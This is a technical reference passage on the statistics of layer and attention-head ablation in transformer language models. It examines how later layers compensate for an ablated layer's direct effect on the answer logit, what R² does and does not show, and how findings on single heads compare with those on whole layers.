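The intercept a is the same for every prompt. The slope b is the extra compensation that goes with each extra logit of direct effect. The error e is the prompt's distance above or below the line. The usual fitting method, least squares, leaves the errors uncorrelated with DE, so the variance of CE is the sum of a part due to the line and a part due to the errors. R² is the first part as a share of the whole:

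R² = b²·Var(DE) / Var(CE) = 1 − Var(e) / Var(CE)

The slope measures how much compensation rises with the direct effect, and R² measures how closely individual prompts follow the line. If a layer had a slope of 0.1 and an R² of 0.99, the later layers would restore very little, but the amount would be very predictable.

The share of the loss that the later layers restore is the average CE divided by the average DE, which equals the slope b only if the intercept is zero. If a layer contributes 1 logit on average and the slope is 0.69, the later layers would restore 39% of the average loss with an intercept of −0.3, and 89% with an intercept of +0.2. McGrath and colleagues' summary by depth leaves out the intercept.

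Except where a source is named, the derivations and worked numbers that follow are this reference's own arithmetic.

### What the 92% is a share of

McGrath and colleagues describe the 92% figure in several ways that don't agree. In one caption, they write that compensation explains 92% of the variance in the changes between the intact and the ablated network. In the main text, they write that the Hydra effect explains 92% of the variance in the changed direct effects of later layers. In the same caption, they also describe a linear regression between direct and compensatory effects, which is the calculation they did.

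By that calculation, the direct effect of layer 23 explains 92% of the variance in the compensatory effect, so compensation is the variable being predicted. Compensation can't explain 92% of the variance in the summed change in the later layers' direct effects, because it is defined as that sum and would explain all of it. If "changes between the intact and ablated network" meant the change in the answer logit, the figure would be different, and probably lower, as the next calculation shows.

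The word "explains" is also confusing. R² is the square of the correlation, so it is the same whichever variable goes on the horizontal axis. University of Virginia Library's *Is R-squared Useless?* demonstrates this with simulated data and concludes that R² does not measure how one variable explains another. At layer 23 there is a causal order, since the later layers run after the ablated one, but we know this from the architecture and the intervention, not from R².

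The regression also compares different prompts, whose direct effects were not assigned at random. When layer 23 contributes a lot, the model may also be confident for other reasons, and the opposition from later MLP layers may depend on that confidence. So although each CE is a causal effect for its own prompt, the slope across prompts may not equal the change in CE from raising the layer's contribution on a single prompt.

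### From compensation to the result of an ablation

With a fixed normalisation scale and a neutral replacement, TE = CE − DE. Substituting the fitted line for CE gives

TE = a − (1 − b)·DE + e

The total effect therefore has the same errors as the compensatory effect but a much flatter slope. Its variance is

Var(TE) = Var(DE) + Var(CE) − 2·Cov(DE, CE) = (1 − b)²·Var(DE) + Var(e)

Suppose b = 0.69, close to the 70% that McGrath and colleagues estimate for the middle layers. In units where Var(DE) = 1, an R² of 0.92 makes Var(CE) equal to 0.69² / 0.92, or about 0.518. The line accounts for 0.476 of this, which leaves an error variance of about 0.041. Var(TE) is then 0.31² plus the error variance, or about 0.1375. The correlation between DE and TE is −0.31 divided by the square root of 0.1375, or about −0.84.

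Squaring that correlation gives 0.70, so the direct effect accounts for 92% of the variance in compensation but only 70% of the variance in the ablation's total effect on the answer, even though the prediction errors are the same in both cases.

If the slope were closer to 1, ablation results would no longer track direct effects. In the table, only the slope changes, while Var(DE) stays at 1 and the error variance at 0.041.

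| Slope b | R² for CE and DE | Correlation of DE and TE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | −0.93 |
| 0.69 | 0.92 | −0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | −0.44 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0 |

In the last row, compensation is almost perfectly predictable, so we can't use the size of the drop after an ablation to estimate how much the layer contributed on that prompt.

A correlation of −0.84 is rather strong, though, and McGrath and colleagues report little agreement between direct and total effects outside the late layers. Layer 23 may already be deep enough to count as late. The measured total effects may also contain variation that the formula leaves out, because they include the change in the normalisation scale and whatever the replacement output adds to the answer logit.

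### A narrow range of direct effects lowers R²

R² depends on how much the direct effect varies from prompt to prompt, as well as on how the later layers behave. This is easiest to see from the ratio of explained to unexplained variance:

R² / (1 − R²) = b²·Var(DE) / Var(e)

If the standard deviation of DE shrinks to a tenth while the slope and the errors stay the same, the ratio shrinks to a hundredth. In the worked example, it falls from 11.5 to 0.115, which lowers R² from 0.92 to about 0.10. The next table shows some steps in between and the margin of error for the slope if all 1,209 prompts were independent.

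| Standard deviation of DE | R² for CE and DE | Correlation of DE and TE | 95% interval for the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | −0.84 | 0.69 ± 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | −0.61 | 0.69 ± 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | −0.29 | 0.69 ± 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.15 | 0.69 ± 0.11 |

Statisticians call this range restriction. *The effect of range restriction on personnel selection* credits Karl Pearson with identifying it in 1903. In a simulation from the University of Virginia Library, y depends on x in the same way throughout, with the same random errors. R² falls from 0.94 when x runs from 1 to 10 to 0.15 when x runs only from 1 to 2, although the average squared error of the predictions is identical.

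R² can therefore rise and fall with depth even if the compensating mechanism stays the same. Suppose later layers always restored 69% of a lost contribution, with errors of the same size, wherever the loss occurred. R² would still be low at layers that contribute about the same small amount on every prompt and high at layers whose contribution varies a lot. Early attention layers have almost no direct effect, so the narrow range of their contributions plausibly explains at least part of their low R². This explanation is less convincing for the last few layers, which contribute considerably.

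If the standard deviation in the wider range is known, one can estimate the correlation that range would have produced. The CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/rest* explains this correction for IQ scores between 95 and 105. It multiplies the ratio above, R² / (1 − R²), by the square of the ratio of the wider range's standard deviation to the narrower range's. But the correction assumes that the same line continues into the wider range. If an early layer never contributes more than a tenth of a logit, nobody knows how the later layers would respond to the loss of a whole logit.

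Researchers can set the size of the loss themselves instead of relying on its natural range. Ahmad and colleagues did this for individual neurons and similar small units in four models that judged statements true or false. They moved the activation of the most important units in steps from its ordinary value to its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. They fitted a line to each later unit's response at three of these steps, then used it to predict the response at two steps in between. The median error was 9% of the unit's range of responses, and R² on the two predicted steps was between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. This is better evidence for a proportional response than a line fitted across prompts, because the researchers controlled how much of the signal was missing. But it covers only single units and one task, so it can't replace the depth profile for whole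 layers.

### Correlating a difference with one of its parts

Stroke researchers have argued over almost the same pair of numbers. *Recovery after stroke* (Hope, Friston and colleagues, 2018) describes studies in which most patients regained about 70% of the function they had lost, and the initial score accounted for 80–90% or more of the variance in recovery. Recovery here is the final score minus the initial score, so the initial score is part of both quantities being compared.

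Compensation has the same structure. The direct effect corresponds to the initial loss, −TE to the loss that remains, and CE to the recovery. Since CE = TE + DE, compensation contains the direct effect. Suppose that TE had no relation to DE at all. The covariance of CE and DE would then equal Var(DE), so the slope would be exactly 1, with

R² = Var(DE) / (Var(DE) + Var(TE))

If the two variances were equal, R² would be 0.5, a correlation of 0.71. A slope of 1 can mean that the later layers replace each lost logit, or that the total effect varies for reasons unrelated to the layer's own contribution. Early ablations have large total effects and tiny direct ones, so a slope of 1 or more at an early layer would not be evidence of fuller repair.

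To show how the correlation can mislead, Hope and colleagues shuffled the final scores of simulated patients who had recovered 70% of their lost function. The final scores then had no relation to the initial ones, but the correlation between initial score and recovery hardly changed. The worked example for layer 23 behaves similarly. Shuffling its total effects among the prompts and recomputing CE would raise the slope to 1 and lower R² only from 0.92 to 0.88. No reordering could bring R² below 0.86, because it can't be less than 1 − Var(TE) / Var(DE) when TE varies less than DE. Most of the 92% therefore arises because total effects vary much less than direct effects.

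That simpler fact still needs an explanation. Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022) defend the stroke findings on this ground in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*. They cite the statistician P. D. Oldham, who argued in 1962 that a change in variance between two measurements must have a cause. They conclude that zero is the wrong value to test the correlation against, and that researchers should test whether the two variances differ.

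The argument is even stronger for ablation. If no later layer responded, TE would be −DE on every prompt and both would have the same variance. In the worked example Var(TE) is only 14% of Var(DE), so the later layers must be responding. Oldham's test correlates the change with the average of the first and second measurements, which gives zero whenever the variances are equal and 0.90 in the worked example. So the compensation at layer 23 isn't just an artifact of the built-in link between CE and DE, but that link does make R² a poor measure of how proportional the compensation is.

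Compensation that isn't proportional to the loss can also produce a high R². Hope and colleagues simulated patients who all gained 33 points on a 66-point scale, except that nobody could go above the maximum. The correlation between initial score and recovery was −0.90, although recovery was not proportional. In a language model, the equivalent would be later layers restoring all of the loss up to a fixed limit and none beyond it. If losses were spread evenly between zero and twice that limit, a straight line fitted to the points would have an R² of about 0.80 and a slope of 0.5, even though the later layers restored 75% of the total loss. The bend would be visible in a plot of the points but not in the R² and slope.

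Goldsmith and colleagues compared such rules by fitting each one to 80% of the patients and testing its predictions on the other 20%. Proportional recovery did better than a constant gain with a ceiling in three real datasets. It explained between 35% and 56% of the variance in the final scores, well below the figures usually quoted for recovery. The corresponding figures for layer 23 are 70% of the variance in the total effect and 92% of the variance in compensation. Rules for compensation could be compared in the same way, by testing how well each one predicts the drop in the answer logit on new prompts.

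Measurement error is a further problem in medicine. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* describes trials in which blood pressure drugs seemed to work best in patients with very high initial readings, but the pattern disappeared under suitable analysis. A first reading that is high by chance makes the later fall look larger. A model's forward pass has no such random error. But if a researcher calculates compensation by adding DE to TE, any inaccuracy in DE enters both axes and pulls the slope towards 1. One source of inaccuracy is the choice between a fixed and a recomputed normalisation scale. McGrath and colleagues' definition largely avoids this problem because it sums the changes in the later layers directly.

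### Pooled layers, related prompts and unidentified components

McGrath and colleagues also plot all the attention layers in one graph. A line fitted to such a pooled plot mixes differences between layers with differences between prompts, while 32 separate lines would capture only the differences between prompts within each layer. Suppose two layers have average direct effects of 0 and 2 logits and average compensatory effects of 0 and 1.4 logits. Within each layer, the direct and compensatory effects are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.2 logits. Separate fits give both layers a slope and an R² of zero, but a pooled fit gives a slope of 0.56 and an R² of 0.74, only because the layer with the larger average direct effect also gets more compensation on average.

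Pooling different kinds of prompts can also hide a relation. When Ahmad and colleagues gave true and false statements the same intercept, the median R² of their fitted lines was between 0.50 and 0.76, depending on the model. With a separate intercept for each kind of statement, it rose to between 0.82 and 0.91. The later units also received information about the answer by other routes, which shifted the two lines apart without changing their slope. In the CounterFact prompts, the model recalls some answers and guesses others, so pooling them could hide similar groups.

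The groups also affect the margin of error. Many CounterFact prompts share a relation, such as the sport someone plays, so they end in similar words and probably produce similar effects. Suppose the 1,209 prompts fell into 30 relations of equal size, and prompts with the same relation had a correlation of 0.3 in both their direct effects and their errors. The standard error of the slope would then be about 2.1 times what it would be if the prompts were independent. The slope at layer 23 would still be quite precise, but a slope from a layer with a narrow range of direct effects might be almost useless.

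A practical remedy is the bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on many samples drawn with replacement from the original data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, recommend it for interpretability research. They calculated the exact causal effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John, and found that it varied widely between prompts of the same kind. They conclude that a component's importance depends partly on the prompts and replacements the researcher uses. For CounterFact, it would be better to draw whole relations than single prompts, so that each sample preserves the similarity between prompts that share a relation.

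R² is no better than the slope at identifying the component responsible. Unlike their slopes, the R² values of the attention and MLP responses don't add up to the R² of the combined response. Suppose the attention layers contribute 0.35·DE + u and the MLP layers 0.34·DE − u, where u is unrelated to DE and has a tenth of its variance. Each response alone has an R² of about 0.55, but their sum has an R² of 1 because the u terms cancel. Interactions, in which one later component's response depends on another's, make it even harder to attribute the compensation to individual components.

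The fit also doesn't show which property of the missing output triggers compensation. A layer that contributes more to the answer may simply write a longer vector, and later layers might be reacting to the size of the change when that vector is removed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tests this in a vision model that combines attention with another kind of layer. It compares ordinary ablations with control ablations of the same size that are unrelated to what the block computed. Compensation depended on the block's content, not the size of the change. A similar control in a language model would show whether the high R² merely reflects size.

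### What to report for each layer

A study that compares compensation at different depths should report each layer's intercept and slope, with an interval for the slope that accounts for related prompts. It should also report the standard deviation of the direct effects and the variance of the errors, so that readers can distinguish a change in how later layers respond from a change in the spread of the data. The mean total effect is needed too, because ablating a layer with a slope near 1 can still lower the answer logit by a large constant amount.

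Hope and colleagues ask stroke researchers to report the correlation of the initial score with recovery, its correlation with the final score, and the ratio of the two standard deviations. For ablation, these correspond to the correlation of DE with CE, the correlation of DE with TE, and the standard deviation of TE divided by that of DE. Anyone who has measured direct and total effects can calculate all three without further ablations.

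Much of this is recoverable from what McGrath and colleagues already plot. Given the slope and R² for a layer, the error variance is

Var(e) = b²·Var(DE)·(1 − R²) / R²

so the main number missing from their summary by depth is the spread of the direct effects at each layer. With it, one could calculate how much of the rise in R² towards layer 23 reflects a wider range of direct effects, and how much reflects a stronger or more regular response.

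## Why is the relation weak in the early layers and in the last ones?

The most likely explanation is a layer's position in the model. Compensation can show up in the measurements only if the ablated layer contributes directly to the answer logit and later layers can respond to its removal. The middle layers meet both conditions, but the early layers contribute almost nothing directly and the last ones have hardly any layers after them. A narrow range of direct effects would also lower R² in the early layers, but it doesn't explain why those effects are so small, or why the relation also weakens in the last layers, which contribute considerably to the answer logit.

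This explanation predicts that the relation peaks somewhere in the middle layers, but so would almost any two influences if one grew with depth and the other shrank. Supporting it therefore requires separate evidence about what layers do at each depth, most of which comes from experiments on other questions.

### Early layers supply the inputs of later ones

Early attention layers have almost no direct effect on the answer logit, so when ablating one lowers that logit, the "compensatory" effect measures damage to later layers. The amount of damage depends on how the later layers use the ablated layer's output on that prompt, which may have little to do with the ablated layer's own small direct effect. The damage can also hide compensation. Suppose an early layer's direct effect has a standard deviation of 0.1 logits across prompts, and the damage has a standard deviation of 2 logits and is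 unrelated to the direct effect. Even if later layers restored 69% of every direct loss, the restored part would account for only about 0.1% of the variance in the compensatory effect.

Experiments that remove whole layers support the idea that later computation depends heavily on the earliest layers. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted each layer in turn from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, counting an attention layer and its MLP layer as one. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic and left the model extremely uncertain about the next token, but the models tolerated the loss of most middle layers. Lad and colleagues suggest treating the first layer as an extension of the embedding. Their intervention was harsher than that of McGrath and colleagues, which left all earlier positions in the text intact.

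Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured the dependence between neighbouring layers more directly. Let gᵢ(h) be what layer i adds when the stream entering it is h. For two neighbouring layers i and j, they calculate

δ = gⱼ(h + gᵢ(h)) − gⱼ(h)

Here δ is layer j's output in the intact model minus its output with layer i skipped. So −δ is layer j's response to a zero ablation of layer i, and −δ·w/σ is layer j's share of the compensatory effect. Kim and Lim report the length of δ relative to layer j's output, but not the direction of δ.

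For longer runs of layers, they isolate what the layers produce only when all of them are present. If F₁₂ is the stream after applying layers 1 and 2 but skipping layer 3, and F₀ is the stream before any of them, the joint component of three layers is

U = F₁₂₃ − (F₁₂ + F₁₃ + F₂₃) + (F₁ + F₂ + F₃) − F₀

They applied this to runs of two to six neighbouring layers in seven models, on Wikipedia text. The next table shows the four-layer runs with the strongest and weakest joint computation, and the model's perplexity after removing each run. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model would be choosing from, so higher is worse.

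| Model (layers) | Intact perplexity | Strongest run | Perplexity without it | Weakest run | Perplexity without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M (24) | 34.7 | 5–8 | 15,978 | 18–21 | 156 |
| Pythia-1B (16) | 30.4 | 2–5 | 5,536 | 7–10 | 131 |
| Pythia-1.4B (24) | 26.1 | 1–4 | 7,915 | 16–19 | 137 |
| Pythia-2.8B (32) | 22.0 | 2–5 | 1,119 | 13–16 | 51 |
| Pythia-6.9B (32) | 19.3 | 3–6 | 8,146 | 22–25 | 40 |
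| OLMo-1B (16) | 24.4 | 1–4 | 2,866 | 7–10 | 174 |
| Amber-7B (32) | 11.0 | 27–30 | 45 | 3–6 | 41 |

In six of the seven models, the strongest run was within about the first third of the layers, and removing it ruined the model. In the seventh, Amber-7B, the strongest run was near the end, and removing it did little more harm than removing the weakest one.

Removing layers also removes what each one contributes individually, so Kim and Lim tested the joint component alone by subtracting it from the stream and letting the remaining layers run. For runs of three layers in Pythia-6.9B, this raised perplexity 809-fold, while subtracting a random vector of the same length only doubled it. The rest of the model evidently uses what these layers compute together. The difference was again much smaller in Amber-7B, where perplexity rose 1.8-fold with the joint component subtracted and 1.05-fold with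 the random vector.

### Layers in between write towards the answer

The logit lens applies the final normalisation and unembedding to the whole residual stream after an intermediate layer, as if the model ended there. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, used it on Llama 3.1 70B with ten school mathematics problems. The intermediate prediction was far from the final one until about halfway through the model, then began to approach it.

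They also skipped layers only up to a certain position in the text and measured what happened at later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had very little effect on those later positions, apart from some layers at the very top. So most of these layers mainly contribute to the prediction at their own position, and measuring their direct effect at the last position should capture much of what they do. In Qwen 3 32B, unusually, layers in the first half seemed to store information without building on each other's output from earlier positions. The model began to combine this information around layer 40. This is still consistent with early layers writing features for later layers to use.

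Lad and colleagues used the output weights of individual MLP neurons to find which tokens each neuron can make more or less likely. "Prediction neurons" make a small set of tokens much more likely, and "suppression neurons" make a small set much less likely. Prediction neurons appeared around the midpoint of the models and were most numerous at about 85% of the depth, which would be layer 27 of 32. Direct and compensatory effects were most closely related at layer 23, or 72% of the depth. By then a model of this kind is already building its prediction, but many of the layers that will shape it come later. The comparison is only approximate because the neuron counts cover MLP layers and the whole vocabulary, whereas the compensation figures by depth cover ablated attention layers and one token per prompt.

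### Too few successors is only part of the reason

The last layers have little effect beyond their direct one, which McGrath and colleagues attribute to how few layers follow them. Only three layers come after attention layer 31, compared with nineteen after attention layer 23.

Late layers have few layers after them, which explains why less compensation occurs but not why R² is low, because even a small response can be proportional to the lost contribution. The last few layers must respond mostly to something other than the lost contribution, or so weakly that small irregularities obscure the relation.

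Lad and colleagues found the highest density of suppression neurons in the final layers, which makes the weak relation there more puzzling. These neurons can lower either the leading token or its rivals. If they lower the leading token, an ablation could reduce that opposition and so produce compensation. In some Pythia models, the logit lens prediction became less certain in the final layers, which suggests suppression of the leading token. In other models, suppression may mostly lower rival tokens, and removing one contribution to the answer needn't change that.

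Data from the original experiment could help show whether the relation is weak in the last layers because few layers follow them or because those following layers behave differently. A transformer computes its layers in order, so the responses of the first five layers after an ablation at layer 23 don't depend on later layers. Summing only those five changes gives the compensation the model would have had if all later layers had kept their original outputs. If R² remained high for such short sums, the number of successors alone couldn't explain the weak relation in the last layers, and the layers there would have to differ in what they respond to.

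### If late layers barely affect each other, how can they compensate?

Csordás and colleagues skipped each layer of Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much every later layer's output changed, as a fraction of that output's usual length. They took the largest value over all positions and prompts, so even a rare dependence would count. Skipping a layer in the second half had little influence on the later layers, but it still changed the predicted probabilities for the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer. They conclude that the layers in the second half do important but mostly independent work.

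If the layers were completely independent, no later layer would change its output to compensate, and CE would be zero. Yet in the Chinchilla model the relation was strongest well into the second half of the layers.

The two findings are compatible because one concerns the length of the change in a layer's whole output, and the other concerns only the part of that change along the answer direction, w. Suppose every layer's output has a length of 10, and each unit of length along w adds 0.1 to the answer logit. An attention layer whose output has a component of length 5 along w then contributes 0.5 to the logit. Suppose ablating it changes the output of each of the ten later MLP layers by a vector of length 0.35 along w. Each change is only 3.5% of the layer's output length, which would be barely noticeable on the scale of 0 to 1 that Csordás and colleagues use. But each change also adds 0.035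 to the answer logit, so together they restore 0.35, or 70% of the contribution that the ablation removed.

A large change can also leave the answer logit the same, as when a later layer's output changes by half its length at right angles to w. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, a change of that size in a random direction would typically have a component of only about 0.08 along w, which changes the logit by less than 0.01. The size of a response to ablation is therefore a poor measure of how much it compensates.

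Many small changes in the same direction would be consistent with the result for layer 23, where almost all the compensation came from MLP layers. Attention layer 20's response to the loss of layer 18 looks more like one strong link between two layers. Csordás and colleagues found isolated links in Llama 3.1 70B, some between layers far apart, when they removed one layer's output from the input of a single later layer without letting the change spread. A few such links can exist even if most pairs of layers depend only weakly on each other.

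That dependence is weaker in some models than in others. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with about 400 million parameters and computed the same relative change for pairs of layers in the last three quarters of each model. In a standard 32-layer transformer, about 1% of the pairs, or roughly three of nearly 300, scored above 0.45. For neighbouring layers, the formula is the same as in Kim and Lim's measure for pairs, but Kim and Lim found averages between 0.52 and 0.80 in their seven models. Their averages include early layers, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the highest-scoring pair was near the end in five of the seven models.

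Part of the difference may come from the amount of training. In Pythia-410M, the average score for neighbouring layers rose from 0.35 at the start of training to 0.62 at the end. By then the Pythia models had seen 134 billion tokens, while the *DepthBench* models had seen 8 billion. The studies also used different text and model designs, so this explanation is only a guess. The difference still means that one can't assume late layers are nearly independent in every trained transformer.

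### A longer stream makes each layer's loss smaller

Weak dependence may result from the growth of the residual stream. In a standard transformer, each layer normalises the stream before computing its output from it. Removing a vector of length 1 from a stream of length 5 can change the normalised input by about 20%. If the stream has grown to length 50, the same removal changes it by about 2%, so the next layer has a much smaller change to respond to.

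Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, trained models of the same width with 12, 16, 24 and 32 layers. The final stream's entries varied more in deeper models, and deeper layers came closer to leaving the stream unchanged. To count the layers that do useful nonlinear work, they replaced each layer with its best linear approximation and called it effective if the loss then rose by more than 10%. Their table lists 18 of 32 layers as effective in the deepest model and all 12 in the shallowest. However, their text gives the effective share in the shallowest model as 0.75, or 9 of 12 layers, so it is uncertain how much the share declines with depth.

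Stream growth can't explain the whole depth profile. By itself it would make the response weaken steadily with depth, but the relation was strongest almost three quarters of the way through the Chinchilla model. Stream growth might contribute to the decline in the last few layers, although Csordás and colleagues found that the last few layers of Llama 3.1 70B again made larger contributions relative to the stream. A smaller variance also doesn't always make layers depend more on each other. When Muhtar and colleagues raised weight decay, a penalty on large weights, from 0 to 0.1, the variance fell and their average score for dependence between layers rose from 0.25 to 0.31. At a weight decay of 1.0, the variance was even lower, but the score fell to 0.20.

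Changing the residual connection had a larger effect. In *DepthBench*, the HC design keeps several residual streams and mixes them, while Full AttnRes lets each layer draw on the outputs of all earlier layers through learned attention weights. The share of late pairs with scores above 0.45 was about 7% for HC and 16% for Full AttnRes, compared with 1% for the standard design. *DepthBench* did not measure compensation. But late layers in HC and Full AttnRes respond more to the loss of earlier ones, so the depth profile from the Chinchilla model may not apply to these designs. Kimi K3, which uses attention over earlier layers, would be a good model to check.

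### What the answer logit can't show about early compensation

The relation may look weak in the early layers because the measurement misses compensation that occurs there. Ahmad and colleagues made this objection when they argued that readouts through the unembedding become less reliable further from the output. The explanation by position depends on the assumption that little compensation occurs in those layers.

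The objection applies more to the logit lens than to the direct effect. The direct effect is a layer's exact term in the final sum, so an early layer whose direct effect is near zero adds almost nothing to the answer logit by itself. The logit lens decodes an unfinished stream, which may contain the answer in a form that later layers still have to convert. The poor early predictions that Lad and colleagues and Csordás and colleagues obtained therefore don't prove that the early layers have made no progress towards the answer.

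A layer's direct effect doesn't include the value of its output to other layers. Suppose attention layer 3 writes a feature that means "this person is an athlete", and layer 20 uses it to raise the logit of "baseball". Without the feature, layer 20 would contribute 1 logit less. If layer 3 is ablated and layer 5 restores 80% of the feature, layer 20 contributes only 0.2 logits less, assuming its contribution is proportional to the feature's strength. The direct effects of layers 3 and 5 are zero both before and after the ablation.

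The measured values would be DE = 0, TE = −0.2 and CE = −0.2. This looks like slight damage with no compensation, although layer 5 has prevented most of the loss. The values would be the same for a layer whose feature contributes only 0.2 logits and is not restored at all.

Some results are compatible with hidden repair of this kind. In experiments by Lad and colleagues, removing one middle layer did little damage, even though the layers in the first half of a model probably build features that later layers need. In Kim and Lim's experiments, the loss also grew faster than the number of layers removed. In Pythia-410M, removing layers 3–5 raised perplexity from 34.7 to 1,486, and removing layer 6 as well raised it to 23,694. Since the logarithm of perplexity is the average loss per token, the first three removals raised that loss by an average of about 1.25 each, and the fourth raised it by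 2.77.

Layer 6 may have been making up for part of what the other three would have done. Or each removal may push the residual stream further from what the remaining layers received in training, so that the damage accelerates even if no layer compensates for the others. The perplexities are consistent with both explanations.

### How to tell absence from blindness

One could repeat the original measurement at an intermediate layer, using a feature instead of the answer. The stream after layer m is also a sum of layer outputs. Let v be the direction of a feature in that stream, such as the sport connected with the person in the prompt. Layer k's contribution to the feature is cₖ·v. If cⱼ′ is layer j's output after the ablation of layer k, then

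feature compensation = sum over all layers j from k + 1 to m of [cⱼ′·v − cⱼ·v]

This is the formula for CE with v in place of w and no final division by σ. A researcher would first have to show that the model uses the feature, by changing the stream along v and checking that the answer changes. The layer's contribution to the feature should also vary widely between prompts, or range restriction would again affect the result. Random directions of the same length would provide a control.

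A second experiment needs no intermediate readout. The researcher ablates an early layer twice, once with all later layers free to respond and once with layers k + 1 to m fixed at their outputs from the intact model. If the answer logit falls further when those layers are fixed, their responses were compensating for the ablation on balance. If it falls less, their responses were mostly passing on the damage. This measures only the net effect, and greater damage from one layer could mask repair by another, so the researcher would also have to fix the layers one at a time.

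Together, the two experiments could distinguish the example with layer 5 from a layer whose removal matters little. If layer 5 restores the feature, feature compensation would track the ablated layer's contribution, and holding layer 5 fixed would make the answer logit fall further. If feature compensation stayed near zero despite large variation in that contribution, and holding the intermediate layers fixed one at a time never increased the loss, compensation would be absent for that feature. Other features could still behave differently, so a general conclusion about early layers would require testing several features.

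## Does the pattern hold for single attention heads and for other models?

The depth profile comes from ablating whole layers of one Chinchilla model on short prompts about facts. Rushing and Nanda instead ablated attention heads, one at a time, in seven models: Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B, GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large and Llama-7B. They used text from The Pile, the large mixed dataset used to train the Pythia models. They ran a million tokens through each Pythia model and the two smaller GPT-2 models, and fewer through GPT-2 Large and Llama-7B.

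### Little repair early, more of it later

After each ablation, Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair as the part of the change in the next token's logit that wasn't explained by the loss of the head's own contribution. Most heads contribute much to only a few tokens, so an average over all tokens mostly reflects cases where the head did little. Their main comparison therefore used only the 2% of tokens for which the head's direct effect was highest in the intact model, or about 20,000 out of a million.

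On these tokens, ablating heads in the early layers led to little repair, and ablating some of them made later components do worse. Ablating many of the heads in the later layers did lead to repair. This pattern held across model families and sizes, but the repair was incomplete, so ablating a head usually still lowered the logit somewhat.

The selection of tokens didn't create the result. For many heads in Pythia-1B, the average drop in the logit over all million tokens was still smaller than the head's average contribution.

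Their curve shows the average repair in logits, not the share of a head's lost contribution that later components restore, so it shows where most repair occurs but not where compensation is most complete. Suppose an early head contributes 0.2 logits and later components restore 0.15, while a late head contributes 1 logit and later components restore 0.3. The curve would rise from 0.15 to 0.3, although the restored share falls from 75% to 30%.

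### Heads differ, and so do tokens

Heads in the same layer varied so much that Rushing and Nanda plotted every head separately alongside the layer averages. They also plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four selected heads in Pythia-410M. For two of these heads, L22H11 (head 11 in layer 22) and L20H6, the model compensated on average, but the amount varied widely from token to token. It hardly compensated on some tokens and overcorrected on others, where removing a helpful head raised the logit of the correct token.

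For the other two heads, L23H1 and L20H14, they saw no clear relation between the direct effect and the change in the logit. They had suspected that McGrath and colleagues found a similarly weak relation because removing a whole layer is a drastic change. The result for single heads counts against that explanation.

L20H14 is the more puzzling of the two because it contributes considerably on many tokens. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the model may repair its loss almost fully. That would fit the equation for the total effect, in which the direct effect has almost no relation to the result of the ablation when the slope between direct and compensatory effects is near 1. But large errors can hide the relation even when the slope is well below 1. If the slope were 0.7 and the standard deviations were 0.3 logits for the direct effects and 1 logit for the errors, the correlation between direct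 and total effects would be only −0.09. That is too weak to see in a scatter plot, although a line fitted to 5,000 tokens would detect it.

This noise doesn't contradict the R² of 92% at layer 23 of the Chinchilla model. Rushing and Nanda plotted direct effects against total effects, whereas the 92% is for a line relating direct effects to compensatory ones. The same data can look scattered in the first plot and close to linear in the second, because the compensatory effect is calculated partly from the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda did not report a line relating compensatory to direct effects for single heads, so their plots can't be compared directly with the 92%.

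Repair may also depend on what a head does. Rushing and Nanda noticed informally that it seemed to be absent for previous-token heads, which copy information from one position to the next, and for induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. They suggest that such basic tasks may have dedicated heads with no substitutes.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* gives some reason to doubt this for induction heads. It ablated groups of heads with four different jobs, including induction, and measured how much worse the model did if another head could not respond. The model tended to do worse when the blocked head was one whose contribution had grown more after the ablation. This correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases and for all four jobs. The test doesn't show how much of the loss those heads restored, so induction heads could still receive less repair than other heads.

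### Why "70% is repaired" fails as a general rule

McGrath and colleagues estimated that later layers restore about 70% of the loss when a middle layer is ablated. The same percentage does not apply to every attention head. Rushing and Nanda give the claim that late heads are all repaired by 70% as an example of a neat hypothesis that their plots immediately rule out.

We can infer little about individual heads from a layer's average of 70%. Suppose one head contributes 1 logit and the model restores all of it, while another contributes 0.5 logits and the model restores 10%. The model then restores 1.05 of the 1.5 logits, or 70%, although the figures for the two heads are 100% and 10%. The same can happen across tokens. If a head contributes 1 logit on each of two tokens and the model restores nothing on one and 1.4 logits on the other, the average is again 70%.

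The rule would therefore be a bad way to correct ablation results. If removing a head lowers the logit by 0.3, the rule implies that the head contributed 1 logit, but the true contribution would be 0.33 with 10% repair and 3 with 90% repair.

Ablation can still help find the components that matter for a task. Rushing and Nanda note that a few components are usually far more important than the rest, so they stand out even if the model compensates for much of the effect of removing them. Ablation is less reliable for borderline components, because differences in repair can determine which of them a researcher includes.

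### How the curve for heads compares with the one for layers

Both studies found little sign of compensation early in the model and more later. In both, direct and total effects were weakly related for many components. This agreement is encouraging because the experiments differed in many ways.

| | McGrath and colleagues | Rushing and Nanda |
|---|---|---|
| Ablated unit | Whole layer | Single attention head |
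| Models | One, with 7 billion parameters | Seven, with about 124 million to 7 billion |
| Text | Some 1,200 prompts about facts | Up to a million tokens of general text |
| Tokens behind the depth curve | Last token of every prompt | The 2% with the largest direct effect |
| Source of the replacement output | Another prompt about facts | Unrelated text |
| Token scored | The model's first choice | The token that came next |
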